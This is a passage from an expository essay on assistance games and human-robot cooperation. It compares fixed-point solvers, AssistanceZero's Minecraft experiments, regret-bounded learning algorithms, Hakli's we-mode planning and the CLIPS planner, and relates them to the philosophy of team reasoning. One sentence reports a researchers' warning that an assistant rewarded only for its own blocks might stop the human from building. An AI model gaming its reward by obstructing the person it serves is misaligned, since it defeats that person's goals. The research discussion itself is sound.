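These conditions are circular. The value of the human's action depends on what the robot will conclude from it. That conclusion depends on how likely she was to choose the action for each goal, which depends on the action's value. A solution is a fixed point, where her choices and the robot's interpretation agree. The solver finds a fixed point for each state and belief at the last step, then works backwards as in an ordinary POMDP.

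Fisac and colleagues tested this in simulated cooking. In one example, the person wants soup, but the robot at first believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A robot that interprets her literally learns too little from this and fails to make the soup. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and switches to soup. Her actions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the robot's interpretation. The next table gives the success rates for four recipes when the robot began with no idea which one she wanted.

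| Simulated human | Human acts as an expert, robot reads her literally | Pragmatic–pedagogic solution |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Rational | 71% | 100% |

In the right-hand column, the simulated human followed the policy the solver had computed for her. The numbers show how much a pair could gain by reaching this equilibrium, but the experiment didn't test whether a person would reach it. Waiting means soup in this kitchen but meant a sandwich in Malik and colleagues' version, because the ingredients and available moves were different. A user would have to work out what her waiting means from what she would have done otherwise.

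There can also be several fixed points, since a reversed code can meet the four conditions too. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the most salient fixed point, and they leave the choice between them as an open problem.

The two-button game has at least three fixed points if the human presses in one step, the robot acts in the next and β is 1. In the first, both use the direct code and earn almost 10.6. In the second, they use the reverse code and earn almost 10.4. In the third, the robot takes the safe option whatever the human presses, so she presses x 73 per cent of the time regardless of her goal. The robot therefore learns nothing about her goal, and the pair earns about 8.2. All three fixed points meet the four conditions. Malik and colleagues' update, applied to the same noisy human, would compare the robot's plans and select the one from the first fixed point.

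So Fisac and colleagues' solver still requires the two policies to fit each other, but it doesn't compare the pairs that do to find the best one. Q measures the team's performance, but each player uses it to rank her own actions. Team reasoning would add that comparison between pairs, at least where one fixed point is better than the rest.

### AssistanceZero and a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Before 2025, researchers had applied assistance games only to small problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. An assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only she can see. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and more than 20,000 possible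 actions. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each action that brings the grid closer to the blueprint and −1 for each that takes it further away.

No coordinator could list the human's rules for that many goals. Laidlaw and colleagues instead fix a human policy in advance and look for the assistant's best reply to it. This turns the game into a POMDP in which the human is part of the environment. Their formal definition makes her policy depend only on the state and her goal, and they justify this by citing the 2016 result about optimal policies. But that result also lets her actions depend on the robot's belief. This matters in a repeated button game, where a person with goal 2 should press y until the robot knows her goal and then switch to x. She can't do this if she has to ignore what the robot knows. Most of the human models they use in practice are less restricted, because their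 actions can also depend on the history of play.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a policy directly in response to reward. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, and the shared reward also varied with the human's actions. The best of many variants built 7 per cent of the house, but it was rewarded only for its own blocks, so it was no longer playing an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

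AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. A neural network reads the history of play and produces four outputs: probabilities for the assistant's next action, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the block type at every location in the finished house, and a prediction of the human's next action. To choose a move, the assistant simulates possible futures:

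1. It picks an action for itself, favouring those that have scored well so far, those that the network recommends and those it has seldom tried.
2. It draws a human action at random from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the resulting state and estimates the reward by averaging over the houses she might want.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't yet simulated, where it uses the network's estimate of future reward, and then updates the scores of the actions that led there.

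During training, the assistant runs 100 of these simulations before each move. It plays many games with the human model in parallel, and the network then learns to predict the search's choices, the rewards, the true blueprint and the human's actions. The assistant plays new games with the improved network, and the cycle repeats.

The assistant optimizes only its own actions and takes the human's from a forecast. It never considers a future in which she behaves differently because that would be better for the pair. The search can still look like joint planning, since each branch of the tree is a pair of actions, one for each player.

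Paired with a human model that imitates people, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house. Alone, the human model completed 71 per cent of the house with 200 place and break actions. Together, the pair completed 80 per cent, with 158 actions from the human model. The assistant did just as well if it stopped searching after training and acted directly on the network's output, so the search mattered mainly for training the network. An assistant that couldn't remember earlier moves contributed nothing.

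### Which human to reply to

An assistant trained this way depends heavily on the human model, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two learned to build as efficiently as possible, one using PPO and the other AlphaZero. Three used behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions. Five people provided the recordings by building houses in 18 sessions. They worked alone in half the sessions and had an experienced player as assistant in the other half. The last three models used piKL, which starts from the cloned behaviour and searches for actions that are rewarding but still humanlike. The next table shows one or two models of each kind. Prediction error is the cross-entropy with the actions of people building alone, and lower is better.

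| Builder | Prediction error | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with the efficient builders did worst, and those trained with the piKL models did best. A coordinator trying only to maximize J would have assigned the human a policy like the AlphaZero builder's, because it finishes houses fastest. But real people don't build like that, so the assistant's policy from that pair is of little use to them.

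The final assistant was trained with the piKL model based on all the recordings. That model plans as if the assistant will do nothing, much like the expert who ignores the robot. Some of the recordings are of people who had help, so the model may react to an assistant as they did. But unlike the human in the other two solvers, it doesn't choose actions for what the assistant will learn from them.

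### Sixteen people and four ways to build a house

Laidlaw and colleagues also built two assistants modelled on commercial AI systems. One learned to predict the human's next action from 10,000 simulated games, as code-completion tools predict a programmer's next line. The other started from that network and then learned to imitate the experienced human assistant (supervised fine-tuning). With the piKL human model, the first built about 2 per cent of the house and the second about 3 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for AssistanceZero. The human model needed 245 actions by itself, about 240 with either of these assistants and 179 with AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next step in training chatbots, because single moves, such as a step to the left, are hard to judge.

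Sixteen people then each received a different house, built it once for practice and built it four more times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The order followed a Latin square, which puts each condition in each position equally often so that practice doesn't favour any of them. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone.

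Participants were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Best-reply reasoning is enough to produce this behavior, even though it looks like that of a partner who has grasped what the person meant. In the games the assistant trained on, people who broke a block at the top of a wall usually wanted a lower wall, so removing the other extra blocks had the highest expected reward.

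The researchers told participants nothing about the assistants, not even whether the three were different. A participant therefore had no assurance of the kind Sugden requires and could only watch what her partner did. Some people may have learned to break one block and let the assistant finish, which would be a reply to its policy, but the study measured how useful the assistants were and didn't test for that. It is good evidence that replying to a realistic human model helps people, but it doesn't show whether they came to think of the assistant as part of a "we".

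The assistant reasons as an individual. It chooses its own actions given what the human is likely to do, even though they share every point it earns. The group could be said to choose only if somebody compared whole pairs of policies. Laidlaw and colleagues did compare pairs of human models and assistants, but they did so to find an assistant that would suit real people, not to decide how those people should build.

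### If the pair is the same, does the route matter?

Someone who wants a house built may not care how the assistant reasons, as long as it ends up with the right policy. There is also a mathematical argument for this indifference. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, if one player alone departs from an optimal pair, the result is another pair, whose reward can't be higher. Each policy in an optimal pair is therefore a best reply to the other, and a player who reached it by team reasoning could have justified it individually. In the button game, the coordinator, the modified update and a robot that best-replies to a user of the direct code all arrive at the same robot policy, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by their behavior. They all earn 10.6 with that user.

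Two robots with the same policy in the old game can behave differently when the game changes, depending on how they arrived at that policy. Suppose goal 2 becomes the more common one, with probability 0.6. The best code is now the reverse one, because it lets the human press the rewarding button more often. A robot that works out the best pair of policies afresh will switch to the reverse reading. The two will earn 10.6 if the human has also switched, but only 0.4 if she keeps to her old habit. A robot that responds to a model of her past behaviour will stay with the direct code, and they will earn 10.4 if she hasn't changed and 0.6 if she has. Working out the best pair afresh is therefore better only if the human does it too.

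In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied a related risk, that the robot is wrong about how the human behaves. Their literal robot gives a best reply to a person who ignores it. A person who teaches the literal robot does at least as well with it as one who ignores it, and their pragmatic robot gives a best reply to this teacher. They proved that in any game with a shared payoff, of the four pairings of robot and person, the pragmatic robot with a teacher does best and the pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching does worst.

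Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game gives a simple illustration. Suppose the person wants shape A with probability 0.2 and shape B otherwise. She places one block and the robot places the last one, and each block earns 1 if it is correct and loses 1 if it isn't. The expected rewards are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Person ignores the robot | 1.6 | 1.2 |

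The pragmatic robot is the better choice here only if more than half of users teach. When a user who wants B carelessly puts her block on the side, the robot takes this as a request for A.

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid where some colours of tile were dangerous. Half of them were paid only for their own moves. The other half knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would earn a bonus based on how well the learner did. The literal robot inferred the dangerous colours at least as accurately as the pragmatic one, even from people who were trying to teach, although the difference in that group wasn't significant. One reason is that the teaching model fit only 70 per cent of the people in that group better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell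 to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, because the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90 per cent.

Giving the pragmatic robot a human model that predicted people's routes better didn't help. Milli and Dragan prove that a model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse for inferring what they want. Similarly, in the Minecraft results, behaviour cloning had the lowest prediction error, but piKL produced better assistants.

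Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that expected accuracy is the wrong measure. They value the person's control over the result, whether or not the robot's model of her is correct. With the pragmatic robot, she can always get the shape she wants if she knows how it will interpret her. The reply is strongest for someone who uses the same robot every day and can learn how it interprets her. It is weaker for a first-time user, who may lose the shape she wanted before she finds out that the robot treated her block as a signal.

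## Two learners and an imagined central planner

Someone who uses the same robot every day can learn how it interprets her, and the robot can learn about her too. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give each side a learning algorithm and prove how well the two perform together. The human's algorithm is based on an imagined planner who controls both players, while the assistant's only tracks which responses have worked well. So only the human's algorithm is anything like team reasoning.

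### A game with a new goal every round

The game lasts T rounds. In each round the human sees a goal θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. In the original CIRL game θ stays fixed, so the robot spends the game learning it. Here the goal can change every round, and the assistant has to learn how to respond to each of her actions. Neither player knows how often each goal will come up.

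The human knows the goal, so after each round she can work out what every other pair of actions would have earned. The assistant sees only the reward it received and has nothing else to learn from, whereas in the coordinator's method it learned nothing from rewards.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret, which compares the players' total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same goals:

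R = α · max over (πᴴ, πᴬ) of Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πₜᴴ, πₜᴬ; θₜ)

Here πᴬ is the assistant's policy, and α is the fraction of the best pair's reward that the players have to match. Suppose the two-button game runs for 100 rounds, with goal 1 in 60 of them and goal 2 in 40. (The model requires dividing the rewards by 11, but we keep the original numbers for readability.) The direct code, x for goal 1 and y for goal 2, would have earned 1,060. If the players earned 960, their regret is 100 when α is 1. A pair of learning algorithms does well if regret grows more slowly than T, because the average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero.

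### One planner for both players

The players face a computational problem, because there are too many pairs of policies to compare, and a coordination problem, because each learns separately. To isolate the computational problem, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues imagine a "meta-player" who chooses both policies at the start of each round and sees the goal afterwards. Like the coordinator in the POMDP reduction, the meta-player chooses what to do for each possible goal without knowing the actual one.

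With ten goals and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. The meta-player can cut this to 10¹⁰ by searching only the assistant's policies and filling in the human's best action for each goal, as Malik and colleagues' solver did. To search these efficiently, it treats each of the assistant's policies as a set of action pairs, one for each thing the human might do. Reading the direct code, for example, is the set {(x, serve goal 1), (y, serve goal 2)}. Once the human sees her goal, she picks the pair in the set that is worth most to her. The two-button game has six action pairs:

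| Action pair | Worth under goal 1 | Worth under goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x, serve goal 1 | 11 | 1 |
| x, serve goal 2 | 1 | 11 |
| x, safe option | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| y, serve goal 1 | 10 | 0 |
| y, serve goal 2 | 0 | 10 |
| y, safe option | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If goal 1 comes up 60 per cent of the time, (y, serve goal 2) is worth 4 on average by itself. Adding it to a set that contains (x, serve goal 1) raises the average by 3.6, from 7 to 10.6. Adding it to a set that contains (x, safe option) raises the average by only 0.6. A function is submodular if adding an item to a set never raises the function's value by more than adding it to a subset of that set. The value of the assistant's policy is always submodular.

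Submodularity doesn't make the problem easy. A planner who added the best pair each time would start with (x, safe option), worth 8.5, then add (y, serve goal 1) and finish at 9.4. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead adapt a method from *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues, 2023). The planner first gives the action pairs fractional weights, which turns the search into a smooth problem that standard methods can solve quickly. It then rounds the weights at random to get an actual policy.

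The factor 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, comes from the rounding. Suppose the two goals are equally common, x has no value of its own and there is no safe option. The direct and reverse codes are then both perfect. Averaging them gives each of the four remaining action pairs a weight of one half. For goal 1, the smoothed function adds the weights of the two pairs that serve it and counts the goal as fully served. But if the planner tosses a coin for each button, both buttons will serve goal 2 a quarter of the time, so goal 1 is served only three quarters of the time.

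If each of k buttons serves a particular goal with probability 1/k, the probability that at least one serves it is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which falls towards 1 − 1/e as k grows. Si Salem and colleagues prove that, for functions of this kind, rounding always keeps a share of at least 1 − 1/e on average. In their experiments, on problems such as placing facilities and forming teams, the method always beat this bound and usually came close to the optimum.

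### The limit at 63 per cent

Even for a planner who controls both players, no fast method can guarantee a larger share in every game. In one example, a robot can bring any one of many ready-packed lunch boxes. The person wants one particular food and presses one of k buttons, which have no value in themselves. The best joint policy chooses k boxes that together contain as many of the foods as possible and assigns one to each button.

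Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some choice of k boxes covers every food from cases where no choice covers more than slightly above 63 per cent of them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a fast learner with a better guarantee could be used to distinguish these cases. Someone could feed it randomly drawn foods, check every pair of policies it tried, and answer "yes" if any pair covered too many foods for the second case. This test would never answer "yes" in the second case, and would answer "yes" in the first with at least a fixed probability.

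A fast test like this would show that RP = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check also has a fast randomized algorithm that errs in only one direction. Whether RP = NP is an open question, but unless the two are equal, no algorithm that is fast in every round can bring the average shortfall towards zero at a reasonable rate for any α above 1 − 1/e.

The limit concerns large games. In the two-button game, the planner can compare all 36 pairs and aim for the best one, with α equal to 1.

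### The human plans and the assistant adapts

The two players still have to learn separately. In each round, the human's side does the following:

1. It observes the current goal.
2. It runs the central planner's algorithm on the goals from all earlier rounds, which produces a policy for each player.
3. It applies the human's policy to the current goal and plays the resulting action.

It never uses the assistant's half of the answer. It also doesn't use what the assistant actually did, because the planner's algorithm takes only past goals as input.

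The assistant's side is simpler:

1. It observes the human's action.
2. It plays the response that its learner for that action currently recommends.
3. It observes the reward and updates that learner.

In the two-button game, the assistant has one learner for x and another for y, and each chooses among three responses like a gambler choosing among three slot machines. If the human is using the direct code, the assistant soon learns that serving goal 1 after x earns 11, while the safe option earns 8.5 and serving goal 2 earns 1. As Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out, the assistant needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives. It doesn't have to know what x means, or even that the human has goals.

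When the planner changes the code, the assistant can misread the human until it adapts. Suppose goal 2 becomes the more common one, with probability 0.6, and the human's side switches to the reverse code. Once both players have adapted, the new code yields 0.2 more reward per round than the old one. Until then, each misreading loses 10 units of reward, which take 50 rounds of the new code to recover. The planner should therefore switch rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly when the planner does switch.

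Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make this precise in a lemma:

total regret ≤ planner's regret + assistant's tracking regret + δT

Tracking regret compares the assistant with the best sequence of policies that changes only a limited number of times. In the lemma, the planner's switches exceed this limit with probability at most δ. Setting δ to 1/T makes the last term equal to 1.

The proof uses the total reward the players would have received if the assistant had always followed the planner's policy for it. Suppose this total is 1,050 in the 100-round example. The planner's regret is then 10, because the best pair would have received 1,060, and the loss from coordinating is 90, because the players actually received 960. This loss can't be larger than the tracking regret, because the planner's sequence of assistant policies is one of those that tracking regret compares against.

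Ananthakrishnan and colleagues keep the planner stable by using an optimization method that usually keeps its previous answer. They also reuse the same random numbers for rounding in every round, so that unchanged fractions give an unchanged policy. The planner then switches roughly √T times. With p switches, the assistant's tracking regret grows like √(Tp), which is T^(3/4) when p is √T. The planner's regret grows like √T, so the regret from coordinating dominates. The main theorem therefore gives regret that grows like T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and the sizes of the action sets, measured against 1 − 1/e of the best pair's reward.

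This is slow, since cutting the average shortfall to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Even if the constant hidden in the bound is 1, the bound guarantees nothing about the two-button game for at least the first 100 million rounds. The learners might do much better than this worst case, but the paper is purely theoretical and includes no experiments.

The guarantee also requires that the goals don't depend on how the players have behaved. Suppose there are three goals but only two buttons, and the players earn 1 when the assistant guesses the goal. The best fixed pair of policies leaves out the rarest goal and is right at least two thirds of the time. But an opponent who watches the game and picks each goal can always find one that the players have at most a 50% chance of getting right.

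A single planner could choose at random which goal to leave out and match both policies to that choice, which would work two thirds of the time whatever the opponent did. Two players who randomize separately can't match their choices this way. In the POMDP reduction, two players could reproduce anything the coordinator did, but only because its instructions required no shared random choices.

### A code for announcing codes

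The players can bring the rate down to √T if they agree before the game on a random string of actions to use as an alarm and a code that maps sequences of human actions to assistant policies. Whenever the planner switches, the human plays the alarm and then the sequence for the assistant's new policy. The assistant decodes the sequence and follows the policy immediately, instead of relearning by trial and error.

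In a two-button game of a million rounds, the alarm takes 40 presses and the new policy takes four, so a switch loses at most 44 rounds of reward. The chance that the alarm ever occurs by accident during normal play is at most one in a million. Ignoring logarithmic factors, no pair of algorithms can beat √T in general, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players can reach √T without agreeing on anything beforehand.

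The human can use the dictionary to tell the assistant which code she has chosen, even when two codes tie, but the players can't use it to learn which code is better. Many dictionaries are equally good, so the players can't find out which one they share by working out which is best. Someone has to give them both the same one. The coordination problem therefore moves to an earlier stage, where a designer or a convention can settle it once.

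The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes activities in which people keep responding to each other, such as singing a duet, from "pre-packaged cooperation", in which they settle their roles in advance and then carry them out separately. Gold and Sugden (2007) explain in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* that for Bratman the planning can be a shared activity even when the performance isn't. Here the players settle a language in advance but leave their roles open.

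The dictionary also changes the assistant's job. In the first version, the assistant discovered its part by trial and error, but now it carries out a policy that the human's side has chosen for it, much like the "passive controllers" in Nayyar and colleagues' model. The human's side thus acts as a coordinator inside the game. Unlike the members of Gold and Sugden's open meeting, the assistant gets its own instructions without the reasons for them.

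### Team reasoning on one side

The four questions have different answers for the two sides. The human's side works out a good pair of policies on its own, by comparing whole pairs on their shared reward, and then chooses its action from its half of that pair. These steps come in the same order as in team reasoning.

The assistant can't work out the best pair of policies because it never sees the goals, so it can't tell how much reward other pairs would have produced. It reasons that a response has brought high reward after x, and so makes that response. It compares only its own options and doesn't need to believe that the human will do her part, although it learns well only if she rarely changes her code.

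Stackelberg reasoning offers an individualistic way to understand the human's side. Colman and Bacharach (1997), in *Payoff Dominance and the Stackelberg Heuristic*, prove that it can solve every game of common interests. A human who expected the assistant to learn the best reply to any code she used could choose the same code without thinking about "us", and in this game she would be roughly right in the long run. The algorithm contains neither a "we" nor a prediction about the assistant, so its steps alone can't show which description is right.

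After enough rounds without a switch, the two sides' policies fit together well, but that doesn't make their cooperation collective. Gold and Sugden argue that the intentions behind any Nash equilibrium fit together too, and that an intention is collective because of the reasoning that produced it. On that view, only the human's side could have a collective intention here. They also suggest that an intention is a plan people normally don't reconsider, much as the stable planner keeps its previous answer.

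The human's side doesn't meet the conditions of the simple schema, because there is no common knowledge that both players identify with the pair. It doesn't meet Sugden's conditions either, because the assistant doesn't endorse team reasoning. Restricted team reasoning fits better, since the human would be the only member of the team and would do what is best for both players given that the assistant is a learner. The lemma could even give her grounds for relying on the assistant's behaviour, though not for assuming anything about how it reasons, because any assistant with low tracking regret will come to respond well to a code that rarely changes.

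A pair can therefore do well even if at most one of its members is a team reasoner. But something still has to select the better code, because two players who only adapted to each other could settle on the reverse code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that earlier research on how languages emerge offers no guarantee of reaching the best equilibrium. The planner selects the better code, and repeated play with visible rewards lets the assistant learn it. In a game played only once, the assistant would have no record to learn from.

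The algorithm is awkward for real robots because it leaves nearly all the difficult calculation to the user, whom a designer can't program. Few people would optimize over every goal they have ever had before acting. In AssistanceZero, the machine does the calculation instead and takes the person's behaviour as given. The theorem applies most directly when both players are programs, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues mention cooperative multi-agent systems and the training of assistive AI among the intended settings.

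### When "best" becomes "good enough"

*What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes Bacharach as saying that a team reasoner works out "the best possible feasible combination of actions" for the team. "Feasible" here refers to what the team can do, not to what it can compute. In the lunch-box game, the best assignment is easy to carry out but may be very hard to find. So in large games, players may have no quick way to establish Gold and Sugden's premise that one profile is uniquely best, even when that premise is true.

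One could weaken the premise to the claim that a pair of policies earns at least 63 per cent of the maximum. In the two-button game, 17 of the 36 pairs reach this threshold. In one of them, the human always presses x and the assistant always serves goal 1, which earns 7 although the players communicate nothing. Reaching the threshold therefore doesn't show that the players have learned a code, at least in a game where they can do fairly well without one.

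The weaker premise also fails to coordinate two people who reason separately. One player might choose the direct code, which earns 10.6, and the other the reverse code, which earns 10.4. Both pairs easily pass the test, but the players earn 0.6 if each does her part in a different pair. When one profile is uniquely best, the members can work out both what is best for the team and which profile the others have in mind. An approximate answer can be nearly as good for the team but useless for predicting what the others will do.

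Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' players don't need the best code to be unique, because the assistant never tries to deduce the human's choice. The human can pick any of several good codes, even one that ties with another, as long as she keeps to it long enough for the assistant to learn it.

Two team reasoners who both had the necessary information could run the same approximate algorithm with the same random numbers. Each would then know which profile the other had found, but would do her part because their shared method had selected that profile. Sugden could accept this more easily than Bacharach, since Sugden counts following a less than ideal convention as team reasoning.

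## Robots designed to plan as members of a group

If two team reasoners run the same search on the same problem, each can find the same plan and do her part in it. The philosopher Raul Hakli proposed that robots should work with people in this way. He applies the theory of team reasoning directly to robots and extends it from single actions to whole plans. He assumes that the human and the robot both know their shared goal, so his proposal has no counterpart to the hidden θ of a CIRL game. CLIPS, a program from 2024, plans for a human and a robot when only the human knows the goal.

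### Three modes of acting

Hakli builds on Raimo Tuomela, a philosopher of collective action who distinguished three ways a member of a group can act. In the I-mode, she acts on her own beliefs, desires and intentions. In the pro-group I-mode, she still does so, but she has adopted the group's goal and pursues it as she would a private one. In the we-mode, she acts on what she takes to be the group's beliefs and goals, asking what "we" should do and then doing her part.

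Someone in the pro-group I-mode resembles the benefactor in Pacuit and Roy's lectures, and someone in the we-mode resembles a team reasoner. In *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010) related Bacharach's theory to Tuomela's distinction between these modes.

The we-mode has three features. Members act for a group reason, such as the fact that their group has decided to paint its house. Their goal meets a collectivity condition, meaning that if it is satisfied for one member, it is necessarily satisfied for all. Members are collectively committed, so normally nobody may drop out without the group's permission. Tuomela, in *Response to Kirk Ludwig’s paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*, gives the example of building a bridge. In the we-mode, the members have one goal, which each holds as "ours". In the I-mode, each person has her own goal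 of building the bridge with the others, and the group's goal consists of these separate goals.

The shared reward in a CIRL game satisfies something like the collectivity condition, since whatever reward one player receives, the other receives too. But it doesn't give the players a group reason or a collective commitment.

### Who takes the first brick

In Hakli's main example, a human and a robot want to build a tower, but both also want to save effort. Someone has to place the first brick, and each of them can take it or wait. Each would most like to wait while the other takes the brick. After that, each prefers that both wait, then taking the brick alone, and last that both reach for it. Waiting is better for each whatever the other does, so both wait and the tower never gets started.

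Suppose they now adopt a shared measure of what is best for the pair, which favours the human taking the brick because she is closer to it. Hakli notes that the exact numbers don't matter. These shared payoffs fit his description:

| | Robot takes the brick | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| Human takes the brick | 0 | 3 |
| Human waits | 2 | 0 |

Sharing the payoffs removes the conflict but leaves two equilibria, one better than the other, as in Hi-Lo. The robot should wait if the probability p that the human takes the brick is above 0.4, but the payoffs don't determine p. Two players in the pro-group I-mode can reach only this conditional conclusion. In the we-mode, both start from "We intend to do what is best for the group" and see that it is best for the human to take the brick. She concludes that she will take it, and the robot concludes that it will wait.

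A robot with experience of people might not need team reasoning. If it has seen people take the nearest brick nine times in ten, p is 0.9 and it can conclude from best-reply reasoning that it should wait. Team reasoning is more useful with a new partner or an unfamiliar task, provided that the partner also uses it.

### From the group's plan to the robot's part

Hakli's method, which he calls we-mode planning, has three steps:

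1. The group finds the plan that best achieves its goal, given the plans it has already adopted.
2. Each agent derives its own part from the group's plan.
3. Each agent carries out its part, watches the others, adjusts to changes and helps where needed.

In I-mode planning, by contrast, each agent first makes a plan for itself, and the agents then adjust their plans until they fit together. Much research on planning for several agents takes this approach.

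The agents need a common measure for comparing plans. It might include time, effort and the chance of success. For a robot that assists elderly people, it might instead include their comfort and how easily they can understand what the robot is doing. Since there are infinitely many possible plans, the agents also need a common way to limit the search. They could examine plans with one action, then plans with two, and so on until some plan reaches the goal, and then choose the best plan of that length. Agents that use the same measure and the same search can plan separately and expect to choose the same plan.

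The agents have to communicate if two plans tie or if their searches lead to different plans. They can talk, or one of them can start acting. For example, when both are ready to put the final pyramid on the tower, either can reach for it, and the other will see which plan this rules out. Acting first works only if the first action distinguishes the plans. In the two-button game with tied codes, the human couldn't show which code she was using by pressing x, because x belongs to both codes and the robot doesn't know her goal.

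Hakli describes two ways to use the method with people, who can't be programmed. In the first, the human and the robot form a real group and decide together how to choose plans, which requires a common language or some other interface. In the second, the robot simulates the group by itself. It ranks plans with a measure its programmers supplied, predicts that the human will follow the best one, and watches what she does. If she departs from that plan, the robot finds the best plan consistent with what has happened so far and adjusts its measure to predict her better in future.

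That last adjustment could mislead a robot in an assistance game. Suppose a user in the two-button game has always used the reverse code, which is worth 10.4. The robot should plan around her habit. But if it changes its measure until the reverse code ranks first, it may conclude that she gets more from pressing y than from pressing x, when she has simply never tried the better code.

Planning for the pair can also lead a robot to help without a separate rule for helping. If the human is struggling to place a block, the best plan for the pair may now be for the robot to hold the tower steady. Hakli also wants robots to take the initiative. In a search for a missing person, for instance, a robot could go around one side of an obstacle and leave the other side to its human partner.

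Hakli presented the method as a sketch that still needed building and testing. He expected it to reduce the need for communication and to make robots more predictable, but the gain in predictability depends on people using team reasoning. He also recognised that some existing planning methods, including one by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, treat several agents with a shared goal as a single agent. This is close to interpreting a coordinator as a team reasoner. But Boutilier's method is for Markov decision processes in which every agent sees the whole state, so no agent has private knowledge like θ.

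### An instruction as part of a joint plan

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, introduced CLIPS for an assistance game in which the human can speak. CLIPS assumes that she makes a plan for both players, does her own part and expects the robot to do its part. When she gives an instruction, she is describing some of that plan. In effect, CLIPS models the human as a team reasoner. It interprets her as follows:

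1. For each goal she might have, it computes a joint policy, which gives a probability to every pair of actions and favours pairs that reach the goal cheaply.
2. It looks ahead under each policy, picks out important actions such as unlocking a door, and combines a few of them into a possible command. A language model estimates how likely a speaker would be to express that command in the words she used.
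3. It uses Bayes' rule to find which goals best explain both her words and her movements.
4. For each of its own actions, it averages the remaining cost over the possible goals, then takes the action with the lowest average.

If a person asks for "the red key" when there are three, CLIPS can use the direction she is walking to infer which gem she wants, and so which key she needs. If she asks for one red key but her route requires two, CLIPS fetches both.

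Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors. One hundred participants also saw 15 puzzles each and judged what the person wanted and how the robot should help. In the next table, precision is the share of a method's chosen forms of help that were correct, and plan length is relative to CLIPS.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision of help | Plan length |
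|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Human judges | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| CLIPS with words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| CLIPS with movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal reading, carried out efficiently | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |

CLIPS's judgments correlated with the average human judgments at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for ways of helping. On 25 household tasks, such as setting a table, the other methods' plans were 30 to 48 per cent longer than CLIPS's. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that could interpret images, did worst on the gem puzzles, but that result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

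The experiments show that combining words with movements helps. They don't show how much the joint plan contributes, because the two reduced versions of CLIPS used the same joint planner. No participant worked with the robot. Its partner was a simulated human who followed a joint policy unless the robot clearly wasn't following one, so the partner's behavior largely matched the assumptions built into CLIPS.

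The joint plan the human imagines also differs from the coordinator's. In CLIPS she plans for her actual goal, as if the robot could already do its part for that goal, whereas the coordinator chooses a rule that covers every goal. In the two-button game, a human who plans this way would favour x whatever her goal, like the expert who ignores the robot. If she didn't speak, the pair would get 8.5 from x instead of the coordinator's 10.6. If she said "serve goal 2", they could get the full 11.

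CLIPS thus relies on a shared language, whereas the coordinator relies on a code. English speakers already agree on what "serve goal 2" means, so they don't have to work out which of two codes is better.

### One mind for two agents

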